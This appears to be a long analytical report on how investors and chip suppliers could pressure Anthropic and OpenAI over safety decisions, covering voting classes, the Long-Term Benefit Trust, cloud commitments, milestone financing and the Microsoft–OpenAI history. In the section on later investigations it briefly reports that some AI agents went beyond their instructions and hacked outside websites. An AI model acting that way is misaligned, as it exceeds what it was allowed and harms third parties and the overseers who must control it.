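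The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had made deals that didn't suit Microsoft and had found new investors. It relied particularly on changes in January 2025, when Microsoft gave up some of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power. The CMA had been looking into the partnership since December 2023, and it didn't say what it would have decided under the earlier terms.

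The timing of the decision drew criticism because the formal inquiry had opened only a day earlier. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* mentions critics who suspected that government pressure to promote economic growth had influenced the decision. The CMA stressed that it had decided only whether it had jurisdiction and had not found the partnership free of competition concerns.

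The Microsoft decision discusses safety directly in one passage. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. This may well be true, but OpenAI was also arguing at the time that Microsoft had no material influence over it, and Microsoft later conceded that it had such influence. In September 2024 OpenAI changed its approach and described how Microsoft had used its leverage. The CMA published no separate finding about safety work.

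These outcomes fit the prediction that several competing investors protect a developer's independence. Anthropic had two large cloud providers as investors, and the one that the CMA assessed had no material influence. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for years, and Microsoft's influence was strong. But this comparison covers only two developers, which also differed in governance and in the rights they had signed away. The CMA was also assessing commercial freedom, and a developer that is free to sell through a rival's cloud could still be unable to accept a three-month delay.

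### Later investigations

The FTC reported that by February 2024 the European Commission was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules, and that France's competition authority had begun to examine all three partnerships.

The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Companies had recently disclosed that some of their AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. In *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the agency had demanded records of such incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

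This investigation is about the developers' conduct, not their investors'. But if the records include messages with cloud providers, they could show whether a provider learned of an incident early, pressed for stronger safeguards or resisted taking a model offline.

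## What Anthropic's share-sale documents show

A company that sells shares to the public in the US has to disclose much more about its contracts than the FTC's study did. Anthropic filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026, and a final prospectus in November. The registration statement had 33 exhibits, including Anthropic's charter, its financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and the agreement that governs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, as Rijo points out. US rules allow this only for information that a company treats as private or confidential and as not material to investors. The documents are therefore better evidence of who can vote on what than of how the commercial deals work.

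### Who can vote

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and two of them consist of a single share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
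| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions, including who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't control. If the founders use their Class F share to back a candidate, they win with 50.1% of the vote even if every other shareholder backs someone else. They would still win if Anthropic sold more shares to the public. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

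*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two rules that limit the founders' share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

Amazon's and Google's lack of votes matters little while the founders' share exists, because even with ordinary shares they would be part of the 49.9%. It would matter more if the founders deadlocked or left. Class A shareholders would then decide those three seats, and if Amazon and Google could vote their 28% of the stock, they could have great influence over the result. Amazon couldn't gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, since Class N stock generally becomes Class A only when the holder transfers it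 to an unaffiliated buyer. Class N holders can vote where the law requires it, which in Delaware is mainly on charter changes that would harm their class.

The research on start-ups suggested that rivals would get fewer votes than other corporate investors, and that chip makers would be a good test of this. In a private sale alongside the public one, Anthropic sold Class N stock to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Most of these companies don't sell models that compete with Claude, so rivalry can't fully explain why they all received this class of stock. Anthropic may want to deny votes to all of its business partners, or to avoid merger reviews. The CMA gave Google's lack of votes as one reason for finding that Google had no material influence over Anthropic.

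Anthropic also had reasons for the founders' share that have little to do with cloud providers. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described a plan to insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholder pressure in general. Such arrangements are common, and Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

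The listing also reduced the power of financial investors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), investors with voting preferred shares elected one director by themselves under the previous charter. An even earlier version required either that director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions listed in a private agreement. Now the founders' share can decide every seat that the trust doesn't fill.

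### Who can overrule the trust

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust's trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committee members to be independent directors, but it exempts companies in which one holder or group has voting control. Management therefore learns about new trustees before they are appointed, although the notice requirement doesn't let it block them.

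The trust can't stop a launch by itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's registration statement gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the company to wait. They could also replace the directors they had elected with people who would overrule the chief executive, but the model could easily be released before they finished.

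Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust. Shortly before the October filing, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders do so. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. But loops suspected that the still-private trust agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. After reading the registration statement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

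If Mowshowitz is right, Amazon and Google would have to persuade the founders and staff in order to overrule the trust. But the founders have far more money at stake than the trustees. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Many employees own shares too. If Anthropic's cloud bills meant that delaying a model would hurt the share price, the people who could overrule the trust would lose money and the trustees wouldn't. Commercial pressure could therefore lead shareholders to overrule the trust even if no strategic investor voted.

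The balance will change when the founders leave. Once their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only about a third of the directors in any year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, since it will still choose most of the directors.

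As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis compared this with the sale of Twitter. He said Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors could weigh other considerations. So if Amazon made a very high offer for Anthropic, the board would have better legal grounds to refuse than an ordinary corporation's board would.

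However, the law lets directors decide how much weight each interest gets. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the same outlet that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". A board could use this duty to justify delaying a dangerous model, but it could probably also justify releasing the model by arguing that the benefits outweighed the danger.

### What Amazon and Google have at stake

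The final prospectus has more recent figures for Amazon and Google than the October filing, so the table uses the prospectus figures, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The monthly averages are calculated from those figures.

| | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of Anthropic's stock | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at the offer price | $161bn | $147bn |
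| Amount invested | About $18bn | About $33bn |
| Anthropic's minimum cloud spending | $110bn | $121.3bn |
| Period of the commitment | May 2026 to April 2036 | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Average per month | $0.9bn | $1.4bn |

Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares, but only while its stake is no more than 12%. Converting all the notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%.

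Amazon's 14.6% stake appears to exceed the 12% limit, most likely because the limit uses a broader count of Anthropic's shares, including those it has promised but not yet issued. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a charitable fund and described them as about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be between 11% and 12% of that.

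The 12% limit does little to protect Anthropic's independence, because Amazon could have waived it for the listing and chose not to. It also doesn't limit Amazon's gains when Anthropic's share price rises, because the notes gain value too. Amazon's financial interest is therefore probably closer to 23.6% than to 14.6%. In the earlier take-or-pay example, which used invented numbers, an investor preferred a delay if it owned 14% of the developer but an immediate release if it owned more than about 19%. The real threshold could be much higher or lower, but counting only Amazon's shares would understate how much it loses from a delay.

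### Cloud bills and the cash to pay them

Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon and Google average about $2.3 billion a month combined, although the actual payments may start lower and rise later. Anthropic would owe them about $7 billion over a three-month delay, but only part of that would be a cost of the delay, because it could use the computers for other work.

Microsoft's minimum is smaller. Rijo put the October total for all three cloud providers at $269 billion. Subtracting the prospectus figures for Amazon and Google leaves about $38 billion for Microsoft, or somewhat more if Google's commitment grew between the two filings.

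Anthropic has made a similar commitment to SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models and isn't known to own any Anthropic shares. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported commitments of at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and SpaceXAI. If the first three account for $269 billion, SpaceXAI's part is about $121 billion, roughly the same as Alphabet's. Neither Lichtenberg nor Zinner names SpaceXAI among Anthropic's shareholders.

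This is some evidence that Anthropic's cloud bills reflect its need for computing power more than its choice of investors. FTC staff found that investment and cloud spending were linked in the earlier deals, so those investments may still have affected how Anthropic divided its orders among cloud providers. But it would probably face large fixed cloud bills whoever owned its shares.

Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many could cut their spending with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic wrote that to earn enough cash for its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". Releasing a better model is one of the main ways to attract customers, so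 Anthropic has a strong reason to do so even if none of its investors asks.

For the next year, though, Anthropic should have enough money to wait. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30. The new money would cover those commitments even if Anthropic had no revenue, but it would need more to pay salaries and other costs. By Mowshowitz's count, it already had $131 billion on hand before the sale.

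The later bills are much larger. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion. Mowshowitz reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, covering the commitments would take more than 13 years of revenue, with nothing left for other expenses. Anthropic can therefore afford a delay of some months, but a long period without better models would be much harder to survive.

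The biotechnology company ImmuLogic protected its independence by selling shares to the public before negotiating with a drug company. Anthropic's current commitments to Amazon and Google began months before its listing. Anthropic had already raised a lot of money privately, so it may still have negotiated from a strong position, but cash from the listing can't improve terms it has already accepted.

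### Selling Claude through competitors

Anthropic has quickly come to depend on cloud marketplaces. They accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026, according to the prospectus figures that Lichtenberg reports. But Anthropic doesn't depend on a single reseller, because customers buy through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with one another. If Amazon promoted its own Nova models over Claude, some customers could buy Claude through another cloud or directly from Anthropic.

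But switching clouds can be slow. A large company may already have agreed on security rules, prices and a yearly budget with its cloud provider, and it might be unable to move its data quickly. In the short term, it might prefer another model on the same cloud to Claude on a different one.

Marketplaces also make a staged release more expensive. If Anthropic offered a risky model only on its own service for the first month, it would withhold the model from the customers who bring in nearly half of its revenue. It would lose revenue even if no contract contained a parity clause, though many of those customers would keep paying for an older Claude model while they waited.

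The cloud providers keep a fee on each sale of Claude, and Anthropic's payments to these sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Lichtenberg cites. A provider that made Claude harder to buy would itself lose some of that income and might reduce the value of its Anthropic shares, which makes outright retaliation over a safety decision less likely.

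### Funding that depends on targets

According to Rijo, $30 billion of Google's funding can depend on revenue targets. If the secret targets are far below what Anthropic already earns, delaying a model would not affect the funding.

The listing weakened any pressure from these targets. Just before it, Google still had $20 billion to provide, subject to conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of stock in the private sale, which counted towards that commitment, so only about $10 billion still depends on conditions. Even if a delay cost Anthropic all of that, it would lose less than a tenth of what it had just raised.

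Some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity, and Anthropic blacked out the amounts. Holding back a finished model reduces revenue but needn't reduce the number of computers Anthropic takes, because its researchers can use them. A capacity target would therefore put less pressure on Anthropic to launch quickly than a revenue target would. It could still encourage Anthropic to train larger models, since the company would have to find a use for the computers. AMD's share purchase, like Google's, counted towards money it had already promised. AMD had promised to provide the money as Anthropic installs AMD's chips.

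### Can the structure protect the mission?

Anthropic tells investors that the trust is a way to help ensure the company balances its goals responsibly, and that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns that conflicts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft may be hard to prevent. These statements are compatible because the trust and the founders control votes, while the conflicts come mostly from the three companies supplying computers and selling Claude.

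Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry into these partnerships as FTC chair, said in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Zinner argues, by contrast, that having contract rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Both can be right, since Khan was describing the companies' motives and Zinner was describing their known conduct. No public document shows an investor using its rights to hurry or block a safety decision at Anthropic.

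That absence is weak evidence of restraint. Anthropic's lawyers would have had some reason to disclose a serious threat from a major supplier, because shareholders can sue over material facts that a prospectus omits, but a quiet complaint about a late model would probably never appear. The CMA read internal documents and found in 2024 that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. That finding may be out of date, because Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, which press reports at the time put at about $3 billion, is now about 40 times as large.

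Mowshowitz is more worried about the trust's expertise than about its independence, and thinks it resembles a good governance body more than an AI safety body. The current trustees' backgrounds support this view. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. One seat is empty. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, though Fontaine and Stubbs know about some dangers that AI could worsen, such as national security threats.

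Expertise matters even though it doesn't affect who has votes. Suppose executives shorten the tests on a new model because a large bill is due, then tell the board that the model is safe. Trustees with no money at stake have no reason to accept a false assurance, but they may not recognise one. The board's safety and risk committee has the same difficulty. Its members are Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, though Narasimhan has experience deciding whether to continue with a product that might hurt people.

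An investor could influence Anthropic in three ways, through votes, board seats or contract terms. The share structure almost completely blocks the first two. Amazon and Google can't elect a director, and they couldn't outvote the founders even with ordinary shares. The structure does much less to limit influence through contract terms. The directors can refuse to sign a bad contract, but once they sign one, it binds the trust and the founders too. Consultation rights like those the CMA found in 2024 don't depend on votes either.

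Anthropic also still depends on its investors for computing power and sales. Its cash makes it less likely to give in to them for lack of money, but may not help if chips are scarce. Anthropic warned that cloud providers may give priority to their own needs or to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, owns part of OpenAI. If Amazon did this, Anthropic could shift work to Google, Microsoft or SpaceXAI, but all three also sell models that compete with Claude.

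## Chip makers' financing tied to deployment

AMD and Broadcom make money when data centers install their chips, not when customers use Claude. Broadcom also designs chips for OpenAI, so it can do well whichever developer has the better model. Nvidia is in a similar position, since Anthropic and OpenAI both rely heavily on its chips, mostly through cloud providers, as James wrote for Tom's Hardware.

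A chip maker therefore has less reason than a cloud provider to care when a particular model comes out, and more reason to care how many chips a developer installs. Some chip makers' financing reflects this, because the developer gets the money only as it takes the chips. The table shows the main deals as of early December 2026. Companies measure the orders by the electric power the computers draw, in gigawatts (GW). AMD executives said one gigawatt of computing power can cost "double-digit billions of dollars", according to ARY News' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers*.

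| Deal | What the developer can get | What triggers it | Current state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom–Anthropic | Up to $42bn of credit for chip rent | Rent falling due | Anthropic expected to use none before its November listing |
| AMD–Anthropic | Up to $5bn for Anthropic stock | Delivery and installation of AMD chips | AMD has paid $2.5bn early |
| AMD–OpenAI | Up to 160m AMD shares at one cent each | Chip purchases, AMD's share price and other conditions | OpenAI had earned none by September 26 |
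| Nvidia–Anthropic | Up to $10bn for Anthropic stock, announced in 2025 | No public milestones | Nvidia bought more stock at the listing |
| Nvidia–OpenAI | $30bn for OpenAI stock | No public milestones | Replaced a plan for up to $100bn, paid as chips went in |

Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing, with no milestones that anyone has reported.

### Broadcom lends Anthropic the rent

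Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years to lease AI chips that Google and Broadcom developed together. Broadcom could lend Anthropic about a third of that, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic can use this credit only for the quarterly rent on the chips, by giving Broadcom notes instead of cash.

The notes carry 9% annual interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period" under the contract, Rijo reported. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash, so the interest itself earns interest. If Anthropic spread the $42 billion evenly over the lease, it would issue $2.1 billion of notes a quarter. After a year, one quarter's notes would have grown by about $195 million at the normal rate, or $287 million at the higher one.

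Anthropic could easily afford the extra $92 million, but a default could hurt it much more. It warned investors that certain defaults could make a large part of the lease payments due immediately and limit its use of the notes to cover them, so the credit could shrink just when Anthropic needed it most. It also wrote that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

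Broadcom is also exposed to a default by Anthropic. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom promised to support the equipment's resale value, up to the amount of the loans repaid first. If Anthropic stopped paying and the used equipment sold for little, Broadcom might have to make up some of the difference. Broadcom therefore has a strong interest in Anthropic's ability to pay, which depends on revenue from Claude.

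The credit doesn't depend on releasing a model, as far as the published terms show. It might make a delay easier, because if Anthropic held back a model and ran short of cash, it could borrow part of that quarter's rent. But it can borrow only by leasing the chips, and the growing debt would increase the revenue it needs later.

### What a six-month slowdown would cost Anthropic

The July 2026 deal between AMD and Anthropic covers up to two gigawatts of chips, with installation of the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. AMD paid $2.5 billion of its promised $5 billion at the November listing, without waiting for the milestones that would have released it. As Zinner explains, those milestones no longer trigger any payment. Only the remaining $2.5 billion still depends on deployment.

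The exact milestones aren't public, so this example assumes that each gigawatt accounts for half of the $5 billion and that Anthropic installs one gigawatt a year from April 2027. The first gigawatt would bring no new money, and the second would bring $2.5 billion between April 2028 and March 2029.

Now suppose Anthropic slows down in 2027, perhaps because it wants better security at a data center before putting its most capable models there. It falls six months behind, and AMD's remaining payments all arrive six months late. If Anthropic has to borrow the money at 9% in the meantime, the delay costs

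$2.5 billion × 9% × ½ year = $112.5 million

Before AMD's early payment, the whole $5 billion would have been late, at a cost of $225 million. Either sum is tiny next to the roughly $117 billion Anthropic kept from its share sales.

A slowdown that left Anthropic half a gigawatt behind would delay at most $2.5 billion of funding, but it would also postpone at least $5 billion of spending on equipment at AMD's prices. If the contract allows later delivery without a penalty, Anthropic would temporarily have more cash. The larger loss would be going without the computers, which it wants for research and for serving customers, and AMD's milestones add little to that loss.

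Amazon has a larger arrangement of the same kind. It will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). A six-month delay to one step would cost $225 million at the same interest rate.

### AMD's shares as a reward for OpenAI

AMD's deal with OpenAI lets the AI developer become a part-owner of the chip maker, rather than the reverse. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant (a right to buy shares at a fixed price) for up to 160 million shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys up to six gigawatts of chips, but AMD's share price must also reach certain targets, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). Each stage also has technical and commercial conditions.

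Meta received a warrant of the same size from AMD in February 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Meta earns its first shares when AMD has delivered one gigawatt of chips, and its last only if it takes all six gigawatts and AMD's share price passes $600. AMD's shares were trading at about $452 on December 4.

At that price, OpenAI's 160 million shares would be worth about $72 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. If each gigawatt earned an equal share of the stock, OpenAI would receive about $12 billion per gigawatt, which could cover much of the cost of the chips. AMD's investment in Anthropic comes to $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and Anthropic gives AMD stock in return. The warrant therefore gives OpenAI a far stronger reason to keep installing chips. If OpenAI planned to install one gigawatt a year, falling six months behind would delay about $6 billion of stock.

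OpenAI might want to slow down for financial reasons. In early December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. AMD's shares fell almost 8% as investors worried that OpenAI would delay spending on computers, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall* (2026). Other chip stocks also fell that day, so OpenAI's shortfall probably explains only part of the drop.

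Still, the drop cut about $6 billion from the value of the shares OpenAI hopes to earn. If OpenAI slowed its orders, it would earn shares later, those shares might be worth less, and AMD might miss the price targets. This would be true whether OpenAI slowed its orders to save money or to make its systems safer.

The project is at an early stage. In November the small cloud company TensorWave agreed to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity, equal to about 8% of the planned six gigawatts. The first of this capacity is due in 2027, and the companies haven't disclosed whether the 457 megawatts count towards the total, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026).

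### Nvidia gives up its gigawatt plan

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced the largest planned milestone financing, in which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies never made the plan a binding contract, and Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. A July news story carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd still described Nvidia as having been in talks over that sum, but this was probably old background text. The change weakened the link between investment and installation but did not remove it, because OpenAI still promised to use a lot of Nvidia hardware.

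When Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity running on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia gets paid when Microsoft buys the chips, and Microsoft then has to find someone to use them.

Anthropic also rents Nvidia-based computers from SpaceXAI, but Zinner shows that this commitment is much less binding than its cloud contracts. From early 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Except for some undelivered capacity at Microsoft, Anthropic can end its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

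The three cloud providers that own Anthropic shares have firmer contracts than SpaceXAI, which isn't known to own any. Investors may get stronger commitments, but SpaceXAI's contract may also be looser because it might want its computers back for its own models.

### Pressure to build and pressure to release

A chip maker loses little when a developer holds back a finished model. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a two-month delay cost the developer $1 billion in profit. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so Broadcom's $1 billion of stock is roughly 0.09% of the company, and its share of that lost profit would be less than $1 million. AMD, with $2.5 billion of stock, would lose about $2.3 million. But if Anthropic took a gigawatt of chips six months late, at least $10 billion of AMD's sales would be delayed.

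The next table applies this to decisions a developer might make for safety reasons. It assumes the milestones are based on chips bought and installed, as the published descriptions suggest, but OpenAI's commercial conditions are secret and might include other requirements.

| Safety decision | Effect on funding that depends on deployment |
| --- | --- |
| Hold back a finished model for three months | None |
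| Offer a model only to selected customers | None |
| Cancel a large training run but use the computers for other work | None |
| Wait to open a data center until its security improves | Funding arrives late |
| Limit the total amount of computing power | Some funding may never arrive |

The two kinds of pressure are connected over the longer term. A developer that installs another gigawatt needs more revenue to pay for it, which adds to the pressure to release better models. It can also train more powerful models, which may need more testing. The additional computers can help with that testing, but no milestone in these deals is known to reward using them that way.

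Chip makers also have reason to oppose laws that would limit where their chips go or how many a customer can use. If they influence developers' policy positions, that influence should be easiest to see on these issues.

### Did Nvidia's money soften Anthropic's position on exports?

US export controls limit which AI chips companies can sell to China and some other countries. Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China. Anthropic has long argued for strict limits because it considers powerful AI controlled by an authoritarian government a serious danger.

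Nvidia and Anthropic argued publicly about chip export controls before Nvidia invested in Anthropic. In April 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to strengthen a planned export rule, and mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as tall tales. In June its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI.

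Nvidia announced its investment that November. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei criticized the US government's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia had probably not yet paid all the money it had promised when Amodei spoke, because Anthropic's next funding round, in February 2026, included part of it. Nvidia didn't withdraw, and it bought more Anthropic stock in November.

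Anthropic's public support for export controls is good evidence that Nvidia's investment didn't silence it. But this was a fairly easy test of independence. Anthropic had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to support the controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. Nvidia also had limited power to retaliate, because Claude runs on Google's and Amazon's chips too. And public statements can't show whether Anthropic lobbied less actively in private.

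A law capping the computing power used to train a model would be a harder test. Anthropic might favour such a law for safety reasons, but it would still owe billions for computers it had ordered, and its chip suppliers and cloud providers would stand to lose sales.

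## Microsoft and OpenAI: a case history

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, years before Amazon or Google invested in Anthropic. The public knows more about this partnership than about most others because a lawsuit brought out emails, text messages and sworn testimony about decisions that companies normally keep private. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. He claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its purpose as a charity with Microsoft's help, which both companies denied.

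That evidence is one-sided. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, noted that the latest batch was a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. The jury also never decided whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, because it found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

### A cap on profits and a veto

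OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the nonprofit would receive any profits above the caps. A cap could help safety because an investor that has already earned the maximum has less reason to push for sales.

The table lists Microsoft's three main investments. The terms come from the undisputed facts in a January 2026 court order, available on FindLaw as *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*.

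| Date | Amount | Cap on Microsoft's return | Other terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1bn | $20bn | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; exclusive right to sell one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2bn | $12bn | Broader rights to sell OpenAI's technology |
| January 2023 | $10bn | $60bn, rising 20% a year from 2025 | Broader rights again |

The caps add up to $92 billion, about seven times what Microsoft put in. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She also expected Microsoft to earn far more from renting computers to OpenAI, and the cap didn't apply to that income.

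Microsoft also got a veto, because it had contributed 85% of what investors put into OpenAI's subsidiary. According to an internal OpenAI memo that GeekWire describes, "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure needed approval from a majority of the subsidiary's investors, weighted by how much each had contributed.

The veto over mergers affected a safety commitment in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. During the Microsoft negotiations, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found the provision that let Microsoft block mergers. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed,"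 he recalled in a New Yorker investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud and eventually made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

The memo supports Amodei's claim that the veto existed. His account of the argument is harder to check, and he now runs OpenAI's main competitor. "Eighty per cent" also seems too high, since OpenAI could have stopped competing and helped another project without merging with it. But a merger might have been the most practical way to keep the promise, and from 2019 OpenAI needed Microsoft's permission for one.

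### Money and sales targets

Altman sometimes offered Microsoft commercial benefits before it asked. In February 2021, while negotiating the second investment, he wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

Mira Murati, who later became OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. According to her notes from the time, Altman told employees that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, had said OpenAI needed to hit the target to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI then expanded its sales team and its business with large companies.

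This is one of the clearest examples in the record of an investor's money changing a developer's priorities. It fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning that rewarding work that is easy to measure draws effort away from work that isn't. But Murati heard about Microsoft's demand from Altman, who might have exaggerated it to motivate his staff. Her testimony, as GeekWire reports it, also doesn't show that the extra sales work took effort away from safety testing.

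Nadella also gave his view on when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT became a sensation, he texted Altman to ask about the timing. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. "Overall getting this in place sooner is best," Nadella replied. OpenAI launched a paid subscription on February 1, after a delay for legal reasons.

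The exchange shows how easily an investor can influence a launch date, since Altman asked and Nadella answered without either needing a contractual right to do so. It doesn't show Nadella rushing a dangerous model, because a paid version of an existing chatbot raised few new safety questions.

### An early GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

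When The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman first denied that it had used any OpenAI model. He later acknowledged that Bing had run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board hadn't reviewed them beforehand. He said they later received approval. The claim that OpenAI advised against the test comes from the New Yorker's reporting.

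OpenAI's board learned of the test by accident. After hours of briefings in which Altman hadn't mentioned it, an employee took board member Tasha McCauley aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the test was "completely ignored".

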